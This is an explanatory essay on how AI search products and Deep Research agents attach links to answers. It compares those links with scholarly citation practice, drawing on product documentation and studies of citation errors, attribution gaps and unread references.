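# Whether the links in AI search answers and Deep Research reports are citations, and whether the answers are sources

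## How an AI answer with links is made, and what is being asked

AI search products retrieve web pages and then answer a question in prose, with links in or beside the text. ChatGPT, Perplexity and the AI Overviews on Google's results page all work this way. A related product, the Deep Research agent, searches many times, reads many pages and writes a long report with links. The companies that sell these products call the links "citations" or "sources". In scholarship, readers can infer something fairly definite from those words about who has read what. Whether they can infer the same thing in an AI answer depends a good deal on how the answer was made.

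### From the question to the link

Each of these products contains a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece using patterns learned in training on a very large body of writing. On its own, the model has only its training to write from. In AI search, software first fetches web pages and places text from them in the model's input, next to the user's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Google also calls it "grounding" in a guide for website owners.

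Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives developers a complete worked example in Anthropic's *Web search tool*. Someone wants to know when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. Whether a search happens at all depends on the request: according to Anthropic, Claude searches for recent or changing information and answers directly when established facts will do. (A birth date from 1916 is about as established as facts get, but the example includes a search anyway.)

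The model then writes a query, here "claude shannon birth date", which stays close to the user's request and wording. Other queries can differ more from what the user typed. In OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", go through the results, and then search for "CHS-114 conference 2025", which uses a name the researcher never typed. Location and saved memories can also shape the queries, so a user who once mentioned being vegan may get vegan restaurants without asking for them. Google's AI features send out several related queries at once, which Google calls "query fan-out". For a question about a lawn full of weeds, one query might be about the best herbicides and another about removing weeds without chemicals.

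An ordinary search engine returns a list in which each entry has a title, an address and a snippet, a line or two of text from the page that helps the searcher choose. The entry in the Shannon example is Wikipedia's article on him, with the date of its last update and a block of its content for the model to read. Some systems then open pages. OpenAI's web search guide for developers lists three actions: searching, opening a page, and searching within a page. Only OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, can do the last two. A model that can't open pages or search within them has to write from what the search returned.

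All this text has to fit into the model's input. OpenAI caps the input for web search at 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and developers can ask for more or less retrieved text within that limit. Anthropic's basic search tool loads every result, relevant or not. In the newer versions, the model first writes and runs a small program to filter the results. So the model may well have seen only a few paragraphs of a page, although the link in the answer opens the whole page.

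The model then writes the answer, with citation markers in the text. Each marker appears as a small number or the name of a website, and contains a web address that the software ties to a stretch of the answer. Google's documentation for its Gemini models includes an example answer about the Euro 2024 football final. Characters 0 to 56, which give the winner and the score, link to Al Jazeera, and characters 57 to 124, about Spain's record fourth title, link to UEFA.

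Anthropic's markers also include up to 150 characters of text from the page. In the Shannon example, this extract gives his full name, dates and professions before breaking off mid-word. It supports the date of birth in the answer but doesn't include the birthplace, which the answer gives as Petoskey, Michigan. A reader who wants to confirm the town has to open the article.

### Consulted pages and cited pages

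A system's consulted pages are the ones it retrieves or opens. Its cited pages are the ones its markers point to, and there are usually fewer of them. In OpenAI's data, inline citations show only the most relevant pages, while a separate field named "sources" lists every address the model consulted.

The gap between the number of pages an engine reads and the number it cites is hard to measure from outside. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined the logs of about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant pages per question and cited five. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to cite everything it visited, but the researchers suspected that its logs left out pages it had read and not cited, because 7% of its citations led to pages missing from those logs. These models are long out of date.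 *What Drives AI Citations* (2026) examined about 158,000 answers from several engines to commercial questions, and found that every page ChatGPT cited was one that its own search had retrieved.

The number of links in an answer is an even less stable guide. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), ChatGPT averaged about 7 citations per answer, Google's AI Overviews 12 and Perplexity 16. *Synthetic Sources* (2026), published a month later, reverses the order of ChatGPT and Perplexity, with nearly 15 cited sources per answer for ChatGPT and about 8 for Perplexity. The second study's questions were about politics, health and the environment, and the two studies may have counted differently. Having more links is therefore weak evidence that one product is more thorough than another.

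### What a Deep Research agent adds

Anthropic estimates that a question about a single fact takes one to three searches, and a comparison of several things can take ten or more. A Deep Research agent repeats the same loop many more times. *DRACO* (2026), a set of test tasks from the search company Perplexity, defines deep research as a process in which a system splits a complex query into parts, searches repeatedly for varied sources and combines the evidence into a structured report with citations. Google's agent first appeared in the Gemini app in late 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google opens updated Deep Research agent to developers with new API*. OpenAI and Perplexity also sell agents called Deep Research, and Anthropic calls its agent "Research".

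According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user states the outcome they need and ChatGPT proposes a research plan, which the user can edit. The user can then watch the research run and interrupt it to change its focus. The result is a long report with a table of contents, a section for the sources used and a history of the agent's activity.

Between the plan and the report, the agent repeats a cycle that *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of such systems, summarizes as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize. The update step is the main difference from a quick AI search. After each batch of pages, the agent revises its notes on what it has found and what is still missing, then bases its next queries on the gaps. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* estimates that a typical task uses about 80 search queries and 250,000 input tokens, and that a task for the more thorough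 version uses up to 160 queries and 900,000 tokens. Half or more of those tokens are text the model already processed at an earlier step, so it reads less new text than the totals suggest. Most tasks should finish within 20 minutes.

Some companies also divide the work among several agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports that in Anthropic's system a lead agent works out a strategy and starts several sub-agents that search in parallel, while another sub-agent handles the citations. A sentence in the final report may therefore rest on the lead agent's reading of a sub-agent's note about an extract from a page, and errors can enter at each handover. The link at the end of the sentence leads straight to the page, without showing how many steps came between.

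### The same model without search

A chatbot that answers without searching has no web pages in its input. If asked for references, it generates them the same way it generates other text, so they look like references whether or not the works exist. Roberta Muñoz, a librarian at New York University, wrote in *The Problem with “Perfect” Answers* (EDUCAUSE Review, October 2024) that phony references had started to turn up at the reference desk the year before. They could be perfectly formatted and include a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to an article. Librarians soon learned to expose them by searching for the DOI in a reliable catalogue and finding nothing.

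Retrieval removes most of the need to invent references, since the system can copy an address from a list of real results. But Chirag Shah of the University of Washington, whom Muñoz quotes, points out that a retrieval system always returns something, even when nothing good exists, and that a generating system does not evaluate the material it gets. A link may then lead to a real page on the right topic that does not support the linked sentence. This problem takes longer to catch than an invented reference, because a catalogue search won't reveal it and somebody has to read the page.

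AI search also changes when readers see the source. *Abstention vs. Hallucination* (2024) contrasts conventional search engines, which present ranked results for the user to inspect, with retrieval-augmented systems, which turn the retrieved text directly into assertions. Readers who used to judge a page before drawing a conclusion from it now see the conclusion first and may never open the page.

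Users can't always easily tell which of these two situations they are in. In the 2025 logs that Strauss and colleagues studied, 15.6% of answers showed no search even though the search mode was on, and for Google's Gemini models the figure was 34%. This has probably become rarer. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, ChatGPT searched for 98.6% of the prompts and Perplexity for all of them. The comparison is loose, though, because the 2025 logs came from real conversations, including games and creative writing, which often don't need a search. Even in *Synthetic Sources*, where every query was on politics, health or the environment, a small share of the answers had no citations.

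### Two questions about one answer

This report asks whether the links inside an AI answer are citations, and whether the answer is itself a source that others may cite as they would an article or a report. These are separate questions. The links could be citations even if the answer is not a source, and the reverse is also possible. The questions are easy to confuse because a text full of references looks like something one can cite.

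In an invented example, someone asks an AI search product when lorries had to stop using the bridge at Oxley Mill. It answers, "The council closed the bridge to lorries in March 2019", and links to the council's notice, which gives that month. The link does what a reader wants from a citation. But a student writing about the bridge still has no good reason to cite the AI answer, because the notice is dated and issued by a public body, and the answer adds only a chance of error.

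Now suppose the marker leads to a page about repainting the bridge that doesn't mention lorries. The link fails as a citation. But a journalist investigating the answers AI search gives about local roads could save this one, note the product and the date, and properly cite it as a source for what the product showed a user that day. The answer would still be useless as a source about the bridge.

Whether the links are citations therefore does not determine whether the answer is a source. An answer can be a source for some purposes even if its links are bad, and good links are not enough to make it one. Its status also depends on what a person wants to use it for, which a label on the screen cannot determine in advance.

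The words "citation" and "source" matter because readers use them to decide what they can leave unchecked. If readers opened every link, the question would be mostly about vocabulary. A reference in a scholarly article implies that a named author has looked at the work and found the point there, and will have to answer for the error if the point is not there. Most readers therefore leave most references unchecked. The links in an AI answer look similar, but it is not clear who has looked at the linked pages. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), a study of how often websites appear in AI answers, defines a citation as a reference to an address "that the platform identifies as a source supporting the response content". This definition is sensible for counting links, but it leaves open whether the platform has identified the right page.

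Google tells developers that citations "build user trust by showing the sources for the model's claims". OpenAI tells users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to open a cited source to check that it supports the answer. Each statement is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that readers are expected to take confidence from the links and also to do the checking that would justify it. Checking an answer with three links takes a few minutes. If a Deep Research report cites a hundred pages and each takes two minutes to check, the reader needs more than three hours to check a report that the agent may have finished in twenty minutes.

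## What a citation does in scholarship

A reference is the entry in a text that identifies another work, usually by its author, title, year and place of publication. Most people use "citation" to mean the same thing, or the act of making a reference. People who count citations sometimes distinguish the two. Clarivate's *A unique and innovative tool for navigating the research literature* reprints a convention from Derek Price, a historian of science, under which, if paper R uses and describes paper C in a footnote, R has a reference to C and C has a citation from R. A paper's references are therefore fixed once it is published, but it can gain citations for decades.

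Price's condition for a citation is that the citing paper, R, uses the cited paper, C. A library catalogue lists works without citing them. In *Citation Analysis*, a review of theories of citing, Nicolaisen takes this distinction from Martyn, who wrote in 1975 that a citation "expressly states a connection between two documents", while a listing usually implies no connection beyond the indexing. By this test, OpenAI's field containing every web address a model consulted is a listing. An inline marker could be a citation, because it links one page to one passage of text.

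### Checking, credit and origin

Suppose a historian goes through seventy years of council notices and counts the bridges that councils closed to lorries. Someone else gives the total in an article about freight and cites the historian's count. Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, lists three functions of such a citation. It lets readers verify the number, credits the historian for the counting, and records where the number came from (its provenance).

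Verification and provenance are easy to confuse. If another historian later repeats the count and gets the same total, the recount verifies the number in the freight article just as well as the original count does. But the article's author didn't get the number from the recount, so citing the recount would give the wrong provenance and credit the wrong historian.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton divided the functions of references differently in 1988, in a passage that Blechinger (2026) quotes in *Probabilistic Obliteration and Formulaic Fabrication*. Their instrumental function is to tell readers about work they may not know and may want to look up. Their symbolic function is to register whose intellectual property a claim is, by giving its owner "a pellet of peer recognition". The owner gets this recognition even if the citing author rejects the claim. Scientists publish their findings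 for anyone to use, and according to Merton, open acknowledgement is the only thing users can give them in return.

Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, had already drawn up a longer list of reasons for citing in 1965. Blechinger picks out a few: correcting one's own work or somebody else's, alerting readers to forthcoming work, and identifying a method. Harwood (2009), in *An interview-based study of the functions of citations in academic writing*, asked twelve computer scientists and sociologists about the citations in one of their own articles. They had no checklist and could give a citation as many functions as they liked. Harwood identified eleven in total.

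Several reasons for citing a work have little to do with supporting a claim. Suppose a paper says "we fitted the curve with Simon's model" and cites Simon. Simon's article describes the model, but it can't show what someone else did with it forty years later. The citation is still a good one, but someone who checks only whether the cited work supports the sentence could wrongly reject it.

### Citing to persuade, and citing as shorthand

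According to the normative theory of citing, authors cite the works they used because they owe a debt to the people who wrote them. The theory's best-known rival comes from G. Nigel Gilbert's 1977 article "Referencing as Persuasion". Gilbert, as quoted by Nicolaisen, argued that authors choose papers their readers already respect, and sometimes cite respected papers "to shine in their reflected glory" even when those papers have little to do with the content. The sociologist Bruno Latour went further and suggested that many references might be misquoted or included just for display.

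Each side has some evidence. Nicolaisen describes a survey by Terrence Brooks in which 26 researchers rated their motives for 900 references. About 70% of the references had more than one motive, persuasion was the most common and giving credit was the least important. But the respondents probably took "persuasion" to mean building a case, which any honest author does. In another study, Michael and Barbara MacRoberts read 15 papers on the history of genetics and worked out which earlier works had influenced them. They estimated that the papers needed at least 719 references to cover those influences, but found 216. This counts against the idea that reference lists acknowledge every influence, although the result depends on how well two readers can detect influence.

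The evidence against Gilbert's account concerns name-dropping. Henk Moed and Garfield reasoned that if authors cited mainly to borrow authority, those with short reference lists would keep the famous papers and drop the rest. But in all four fields they examined, the share of authoritative papers fell as the lists got shorter. Howard White found that authors cite people at every level of reputation, with a slight lean towards the less famous. So the claim that references are mostly decoration looks wrong. This evidence doesn't refute the weaker claim that authors leave out most of what influenced them and choose their references partly to persuade.

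Henry Small, an information scientist, offered a different account in 1978, in which a much-cited document becomes a symbol for a concept. Physicists who cite J. M. Kosterlitz and David Thouless's 1973 paper, for instance, may want a short way to say "that kind of phase transition". The reference then works a bit like a word, and people can use a word correctly without knowing its origin, just as many people talk about Freudian slips without having read Freud. This helps explain why somebody might cite a paper they haven't read and see nothing wrong with it.

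Latour also thought that it would be "disastrous" for authors if readers discovered references that were only for show. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks citations serve only to persuade. A reference can only impress readers who assume that the author has read the work and found something relevant there, and readers assume this because other authors cite honestly.

### What the citing author takes on

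Scholars rarely write these assumptions down. Norman Kaplan observed in 1965 that professors pass footnoting practices on to students by word of mouth, and that authors pick up the rest from the journals they read. But medical editors have spelled some of them out. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) begins its advice to authors with "Read the quoted paper". It also tells them not to rely on the abstract, and to put the reference right next to the claim it belongs to instead of at the end of the paragraph.

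Authors are obliged to read what they cite, but sometimes they can't get the original. An author who knows Gilbert's article only from Nicolaisen's review can use a secondary citation, "Gilbert, as cited in Nicolaisen", which credits Gilbert and tells readers which text the author read. If the author leaves out "as cited in Nicolaisen", the reference implies that the author read Gilbert's article, and any mistake repeated from the review appears to come from that reading.

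Baethge and Jergas use the similar term "secondary quotation" for a slightly different shortcut, in which an author takes a finding from a review and cites only the review. For example, a narrative review might say how common a disease is and cite the study that counted the patients, and a later paper might then cite the review for the figure. This is honest about what the author read, but many researchers who study citation errors still count it as an error. Readers don't find the claim in its original form, the reviewer gets credit that belongs to the people who collected the data, and secondary quotations have high error rates.

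Authors also have to represent the cited work fairly. An author who cites a tentative suggestion as a finding misrepresents the work, even if the topic and wording match closely. So does an author who cites the one favourable result in a mostly unfavourable paper.

Finally, the author is responsible for the claim. If the cited work doesn't support it, a reader can write to the author or the journal and expect a reply. Some editors want to make this responsibility more explicit. Baethge and Jergas relay a proposal that journals ask authors to state in writing that their references are correct, which would hardly be necessary if authors could be relied on to check them.

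### References copied unread

*Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) gives the best-known estimate of how often authors cite papers they haven't read, based on misprints in citations. A paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless had about 4,300 citations in a large citation database, and 196 of them contained a misprint, such as a wrong page number. There were only 45 different misprints among the 196, and the most common one occurred 78 times. It is unlikely that 78 authors independently made the same typing error, so most of them must have copied the reference from somebody else's list.

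The simplest version of the estimate treats each distinct misprint as the work of one person who had looked at the original, and each repetition as a copy. If D is the number of distinct misprints, T the total number and R the share of citers who read the paper, then

R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23.

This is too generous, because somebody who is copying can also make a fresh mistake. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a small model. Each new citer finds the paper in the reference list of an earlier one. With probability R the citer goes to the original, and otherwise copies the reference as it stands, including any misprint. In both cases there is a small chance of a new misprint. With N for the total number of citations, the model gives

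R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D) ≈ 0.22.

That formula assumes that the share of misprints has stabilized. If the process starts from a single correct citation, which is more realistic, the estimate falls to 0.17. Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that only about 20% of citers read the original. *Theory of citing* (2011) extends the data to twelve high-profile papers and argues that copying helps explain why some papers become so highly cited.

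The 20% figure could be too high or too low. A footnote defines a "reader" as someone who consulted at least a trusted source, which can be the paper itself or a well-used database, so the figure could include people who never opened the paper. It could also miss people who read the paper carefully and then pasted the reference from another bibliography. Simkin and Roychowdhury think this is rare because typing a reference from the original takes about as much effort as copying it. *An introduction to the theory of citing* acknowledges that the point led to a lively discussion. This assumption seems the weakest step in the argument, especially now that reference software imports entries with a click.

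The paper also makes an arithmetic error. It says that a four-digit page number with one wrong digit allows 10,000 misprints, which would make accidental repeats almost impossible. The right number is 36, since each of the four digits can be wrong in nine ways. A follow-up, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, uses a more sensible figure of over fifty likely misprints for a typical reference. With so few possibilities, some of the repeats could be coincidence, although 78 instances of the same error still look like copying.

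The follow-up also concedes that some repeated misprints came from papers with an author in common, who may have reused an old reference list. Excluding these 39 repeats lowers the total to 157 and raises the simple ratio to about 29%. R also measures only the chance that someone who finds a paper through another paper's reference list then consults the original. For a paper with ten citations, an R of 0.2 implies that about four people have read it, twice as many as the headline suggests.

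Nicolaisen describes an older study in which Robert Broadus looked at a 1975 sociobiology textbook that cited an article with one word wrong in its title. Of 148 later papers that cited both the textbook and the article, 23% repeated the wrong title. This measures copying more directly, but it only counts people who copied the reference from the textbook, or from others who had copied it, and didn't correct the title. The true share of unread references probably varies a lot between papers, and nobody has measured it well. But it is large enough that we can't assume an author has read a particular work they cite.

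Some references are to works that don't exist, and people produced these before chatbots did. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with an old warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources were "occasionally even imaginary". In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) investigated a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out. Tay suspects that people copied the reference carelessly or that somebody merged two similar papers into one, but adds that the citing papers are so poor that even their dates may be wrong.

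### Claims the cited work doesn't support

An author can read a paper and still report it incorrectly. Since the 1980s, medical researchers have checked for such errors by comparing claims in journal articles with the works cited for them. They call a mismatch a "quotation error", even when the claim is a paraphrase.

Baethge and Jergas combined 46 such studies, which together examined 32,074 quotations from articles published between 1984 and 2022. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0%). About 8% have a major error, usually meaning that the source doesn't support the claim at all. One article stated that immediate memory span is intact in people with Korsakoff's syndrome, but its sources didn't mention the syndrome. Minor errors occur in 7.8% of quotations. A typical one is "42 patients" where the original had 42 abscesses in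 40 patients. Secondary quotations account for 5.3% in the smaller group of studies that looked for them.

Their previous meta-analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), covered 28 studies and gave much higher figures, with a total error rate of 25.4% and a major error rate of 11.9%. Most of the difference comes from a change in the counting. Authors often cite the same reference more than once, and some studies had reported only the number of references. In the new analysis, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations in those studies, which increased the denominator and lowered the error rate. When they applied the new method to the old 28 studies, the total error rate fell to 17.0%. They found no trend in error rates over forty years.

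The new figure may be too low. In the 24 studies that needed no such adjustment, the total error rate was 21.5%, against 12.7% in the others. The studies also differ so much that a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Some of this variation must reflect how strict the checkers were, although agreement between two checkers was good in the few studies that reported it. Error rates correlated only weakly with journal prestige.

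These numbers are the closest thing to a human baseline for AI links. They come from medicine, and mostly from peer-reviewed research articles, so they may not apply to history or to newspapers. A test that fails an AI link only when the page doesn't support the sentence at all should be compared with the 8%, and a test that also fails links for a wrong detail should be compared with about 16%.

Baethge and Jergas say there is little firm evidence on how much harm the errors do. In an earlier study, Baethge judged 21% of wrong quotations to be highly important to the paper's message and only 5% to be negligible, but a paper can contain a bad reference and still be right.

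### How citations add up to a false impression

A literature can mislead even when most of its individual references pass a check. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the belief. These papers cited one another 675 times on this point.

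Of the ten most important papers that reported experimental data, four supported the belief, all from the same laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six covered 35 patients in total. They reported no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, though a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, and the six critical papers received 6%. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so citing authors seem to have been avoiding the findings rather than the researchers.

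Authors mostly stopped mentioning the critical data, though nobody had published a rebuttal, and cited reviews instead. Greenberg counted the chains of citations supporting the belief and found that 63% of all chains in the network ran through a single review article. Four reviews from one research group, none of which contained new data, covered 95%. Greenberg calls this amplification: the belief looks better supported each year because more papers repeat it, although the evidence has not changed.

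Comparing each claim with its source would reveal other distortions. One study had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirming the belief. Some authors also claimed that the protein builds up before other damage appears. Nine of the 37 citations for this claim led to papers that did not cover the order of events. Other citations led to papers that had offered the claim only as a hypothesis, but the citing authors presented it as fact.

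Greenberg chose one belief, presumably because something looked wrong with it, so the study can't show how common such networks are. But others have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes an analysis of 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs. Authors who believed in the operation cited one another heavily, while an article that questioned it received two citations. The 2025 study *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* maps 2,926 documents connected with a claim about water use, and counts how many citation paths end in a document that doesn't make the claim, or makes it without citing anything.

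A reader who checks references one at a time will miss much of this. If a paper says that β amyloid accumulates in muscle fibres and cites a review that says the same, the reference passes the check. To notice that anything was missing, the reader would have to know about the six critical papers that the paper doesn't cite.

### Three readings of the word

People who disagree about whether an AI link is a citation often mean different things by "citation". At least three meanings are in use, each reasonable for some purpose.

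The pointer reading treats a citation as a pointer from one text to another. Citation indexes work this way. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* describes a vocabulary for publishing citations as data, in which the basic record contains the citing work's address, the relation "cites" and the cited work's address. The link from the Shannon answer to Wikipedia's article on him clearly qualifies, since the link works and the page exists. Tay's nonexistent paper is harder to classify, because a pointer presumably needs something to point at, yet Google Scholar made an entry for the paper and counted its 43 citations like any others. The pointer reading also counts the link from a sentence about lorries to a page about repainting the bridge as a citation. This reading suits people who want to count or map links, but it gives almost no help to a reader deciding whether to believe the sentence.

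The support reading adds the condition that the page has to support the claim. Computer scientists who work on citations in AI answers use the word in roughly this sense. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on language models that produce text with evidence attached. In these papers, the models "cite", "attribute" or "quote", most often "cite", and the shared aim is to let readers trace a statement to its evidence and verify it. Silvello objects that this research treats citation as a device for verification and largely ignores credit and provenance. The objection is fair, but the focus on verification is practical because anyone can test support by comparing the sentence with the page, without knowing who or what wrote the sentence or how.

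The council's notice about the Oxley Mill bridge is an easy case for the support reading, because both the answer and the notice give the date as March 2019. Greenberg's reviews are harder. A review that states the belief about β amyloid supports a sentence that states the same belief, in the sense that a reader can find the belief there. The reference therefore counts as a citation, even though the review has no data of its own and the people who did the experiments get no credit. A stricter condition could require the page to contain the original evidence, but then many ordinary references to textbooks and reviews would not count as citations, which seems too strict.

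On the accountable-author reading, a citation is a reference by which an author who can be held to account tells readers, "I have read this work, I judged it good enough to rely on, and I am giving it credit." Teachers have this in mind when they explain referencing to students, as do Baethge and Jergas when they tell authors to read the paper. For example, a local historian reads the council's notice, decides it is better evidence than a later newspaper account, and cites it in an article under the historian's own name.

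People generally say that the physicist who copies the Kosterlitz–Thouless reference, misprint included, without looking at the paper has cited it, but shouldn't have done so without reading it. If the definition of a citation required reading, this reference wouldn't count, and perhaps neither would a large share of the references in the scientific literature. Similarly, someone who signs a contract without reading it has still signed it, and the other party can hold them to it.

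An author can take responsibility for a reference without having read the source. A professor whose assistant finds a source, reads it and adds the reference may never have opened the work. If the reference is wrong, the professor still has to correct it and can't avoid this by blaming the assistant. Most scholars would accept such a reference as a citation. They would be much less likely to accept it if the assistant hadn't read the source either and the professor had added a note to the article advising readers to check the references themselves.

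## What AI products call a source or a citation

OpenAI and xAI use the word "citations" for different lists in their APIs, the interfaces that let developers build the companies' models into their own software. OpenAI's API uses "citations" only for the links in the text and "sources" for every web address the model consulted. According to *Citations*, xAI's guide for developers using its Grok models, the "All Citations" list that its API returns contains every page the agent encountered, including pages it examined and found not relevant enough. xAI calls the links in the text "Inline Citations".

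Suppose both systems research the bridge at Oxley Mill, and both open the page about repainting it but discard it. The page is a source but not a citation in OpenAI's data, and a citation in xAI's. By Martyn's distinction between citing and listing, xAI is only listing the pages, because it connects them to the answer as a whole rather than to particular sentences. The list is still useful for showing developers what the agent looked at, and xAI warns them that not every page on it will feature in the answer. But a reader who finds those pages under "Citations" in an app won't have seen the warning. This could easily happen, because xAI's Python software returns the full list by default and includes links in the text only if the developer asks for them.

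OpenAI uses these terms more loosely outside the API. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, the "Sources" button opens a panel with cited sources "and other relevant links". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* announces "links to sources" and a "Sources" button that opens a sidebar with "the references", and a picture of that sidebar is labeled "Citations sidebar". Earlier, in 2024, the company just called them links. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI* (2024) quotes the company's announcement that more prominent links would give answers more context and help users "discover content from publishers and creators". There, OpenAI mostly promises publishers traffic and doesn't mention checking the answer.

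### What each product shows

Anthropic's format shows more of what a citation is based on than the other formats do. According to Anthropic's 2025 description, when a developer supplies documents and turns citations on, each citation contains the document's title, its address or other identifier, and the exact text cited. In one example, Claude's answer to a user is that the dashboard can generate API keys, and the citation includes the sentence "Keys can be generated from the dashboard". The web page extracts in the Shannon example work the same way.

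Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which offers OpenAI's models, returns the URL and title of each linked page and the link's position in the answer. Developers have to request the list of other pages the model consulted, which gives URLs but no titles. They can also request the snippets the model saw, but only with reasoning models.

Google gives developers "grounding metadata", in which citations link parts of the answer to web pages. In its guide for website owners, Google uses the term "supporting links" for the links in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search. Perplexity calls its numbered markers "citations".

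| Product | Label | What it covers | Passage relied on shown? | Uncited pages listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "Citations"; "Sources" | Links in the text; cited pages plus other relevant links | Preview of the page on desktop | Yes, in the Sources panel |
| OpenAI API | "Citations"; "sources" | Links in the text; every address consulted | Not in the citation | Yes, on request |
| xAI API | "Inline Citations"; "All Citations" | Links in the text; every page encountered | No | Yes, by default |
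| Anthropic API | "Citations" | Passages tied to stretches of the answer | Yes | Yes, as search results |
| Google Gemini API | "Citations", in "grounding metadata" | Pages tied to stretches of the answer | Not in the citation | Yes, in 2025 logs |
| Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | Supporting links | Pages linked in or beside the answer | Not in the answer itself | No |
| Perplexity API | "Citations" | Numbered pages | Not in the 2025 format | Yes, in 2025 logs |
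| Microsoft Azure | "URL citations"; "sources" | Links in the text; addresses consulted | Only as snippets, on request | Yes, on request, without titles |

Most of these rows describe what a developer can get, and a reader sees only what the developer chooses to display. OpenAI's "sources" field can also include live feeds of sports results, weather and financial data, which aren't web pages. These feeds have labels such as "oai-sports", which indicate roughly where a score came from but don't link to a page.

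Where the list appears on the screen also matters. In August 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* reported that some ChatGPT users no longer saw a Sources button under the answer and had to open a menu and choose "View sources" instead.

### Pages consulted but not cited

Strauss and colleagues studied about 14,000 answers from LMArena, a site where people compare two models on the same question. For each answer, they measured what they call the attribution gap, which is the number of relevant pages in the system's search log minus the number of pages cited in the text. They first removed numbered markers that led nowhere and links to pages missing from the log, so that invented references couldn't make the gap look smaller.

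| | OpenAI GPT-4o | Google Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Expected gap on a standard question | 0.18 | 3.04 | 3.12 |

The last row comes from a two-step statistical model that estimates the chance that an answer has any gap, then the size of the gap where there is one, and multiplies the two. The standard question is about current affairs and has five search results. Perplexity's figure is below its median gap because Perplexity normally retrieves about twice that many pages.

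Part of Gemini's 92% may be an artefact, because the researchers counted only links inside the text. Google's API delivers its links separately, as data that a developer can insert into the answer. OpenAI's near-zero gap may be too low, because Strauss and colleagues suspected that its logs were incomplete. If so, OpenAI got the best score while disclosing the least.

Strauss and colleagues also call the gap "ecosystem exploitation", a stronger claim than their measurements support. They treated every page in a log as relevant, so an uncited page counts as uncredited work even if it only repeated another page. Human authors don't cite everything they read either. In the MacRoberts study, the reference lists covered fewer than a third of the influences on the papers.

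The study's comparison of models answering the same question is more persuasive. Each extra page visited added between 0.19 and about 0.45 citations, depending on the configuration, and versions of Perplexity's Sonar were at both ends of that range. The number of pages a system leaves uncited therefore seems to depend a good deal on how a company sets it up.

The gap persists in newer data. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee et al., 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated. ChatGPT cited 13% of the pages its searches returned, Claude 20% and DeepSeek 34%. Grok cited under 2% in these conversations, but the Grok model the researchers tested through the API cited about 26%.

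Amani and colleagues then tested whether the uncited pages mattered. They split the answers into single claims and had a language model check each one against the cited pages, then against the pages the search had returned but the answer hadn't cited. People agreed with the model's verdicts on 93% of a sample. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of all claims had support only in uncited pages, depending on the system and the setting.

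This comes closer to measuring missing credit than a count of pages does, because it identifies pages that contained the information but weren't named. It still doesn't prove that the model took the claim from those pages, since many facts appear on dozens of pages and the model may have learned some of them in training.

For *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), RESONEO captured the data behind 1,249 ChatGPT answers in July 2026. RESONEO is an agency that advises companies on how to appear in search results, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The answers' Sources panels listed 61,332 pages. Of these, 7,616 (12%) belonged to a citation in the text, close to the 13% that Amani and colleagues found. The other 53,716 were at the bottom of the panel, under "More".

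The model opened only 759 of the pages. For the rest, it worked from what the search returned, usually a title, a URL and about 200 characters of text. It cited 74% of the pages it opened and 7% of those that appeared only in the search results.

Longer searches mostly add pages that the answer doesn't cite. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT's quick mode retrieved about 23 main pages per answer and cited between six and seven. GPT-5.4 in the slower "Thinking" mode retrieved about 74 and cited eight. The two modes answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. But if Deep Research agents follow the same pattern, their lists of consulted pages will be very long, and a reader will learn little from finding any one page on them.

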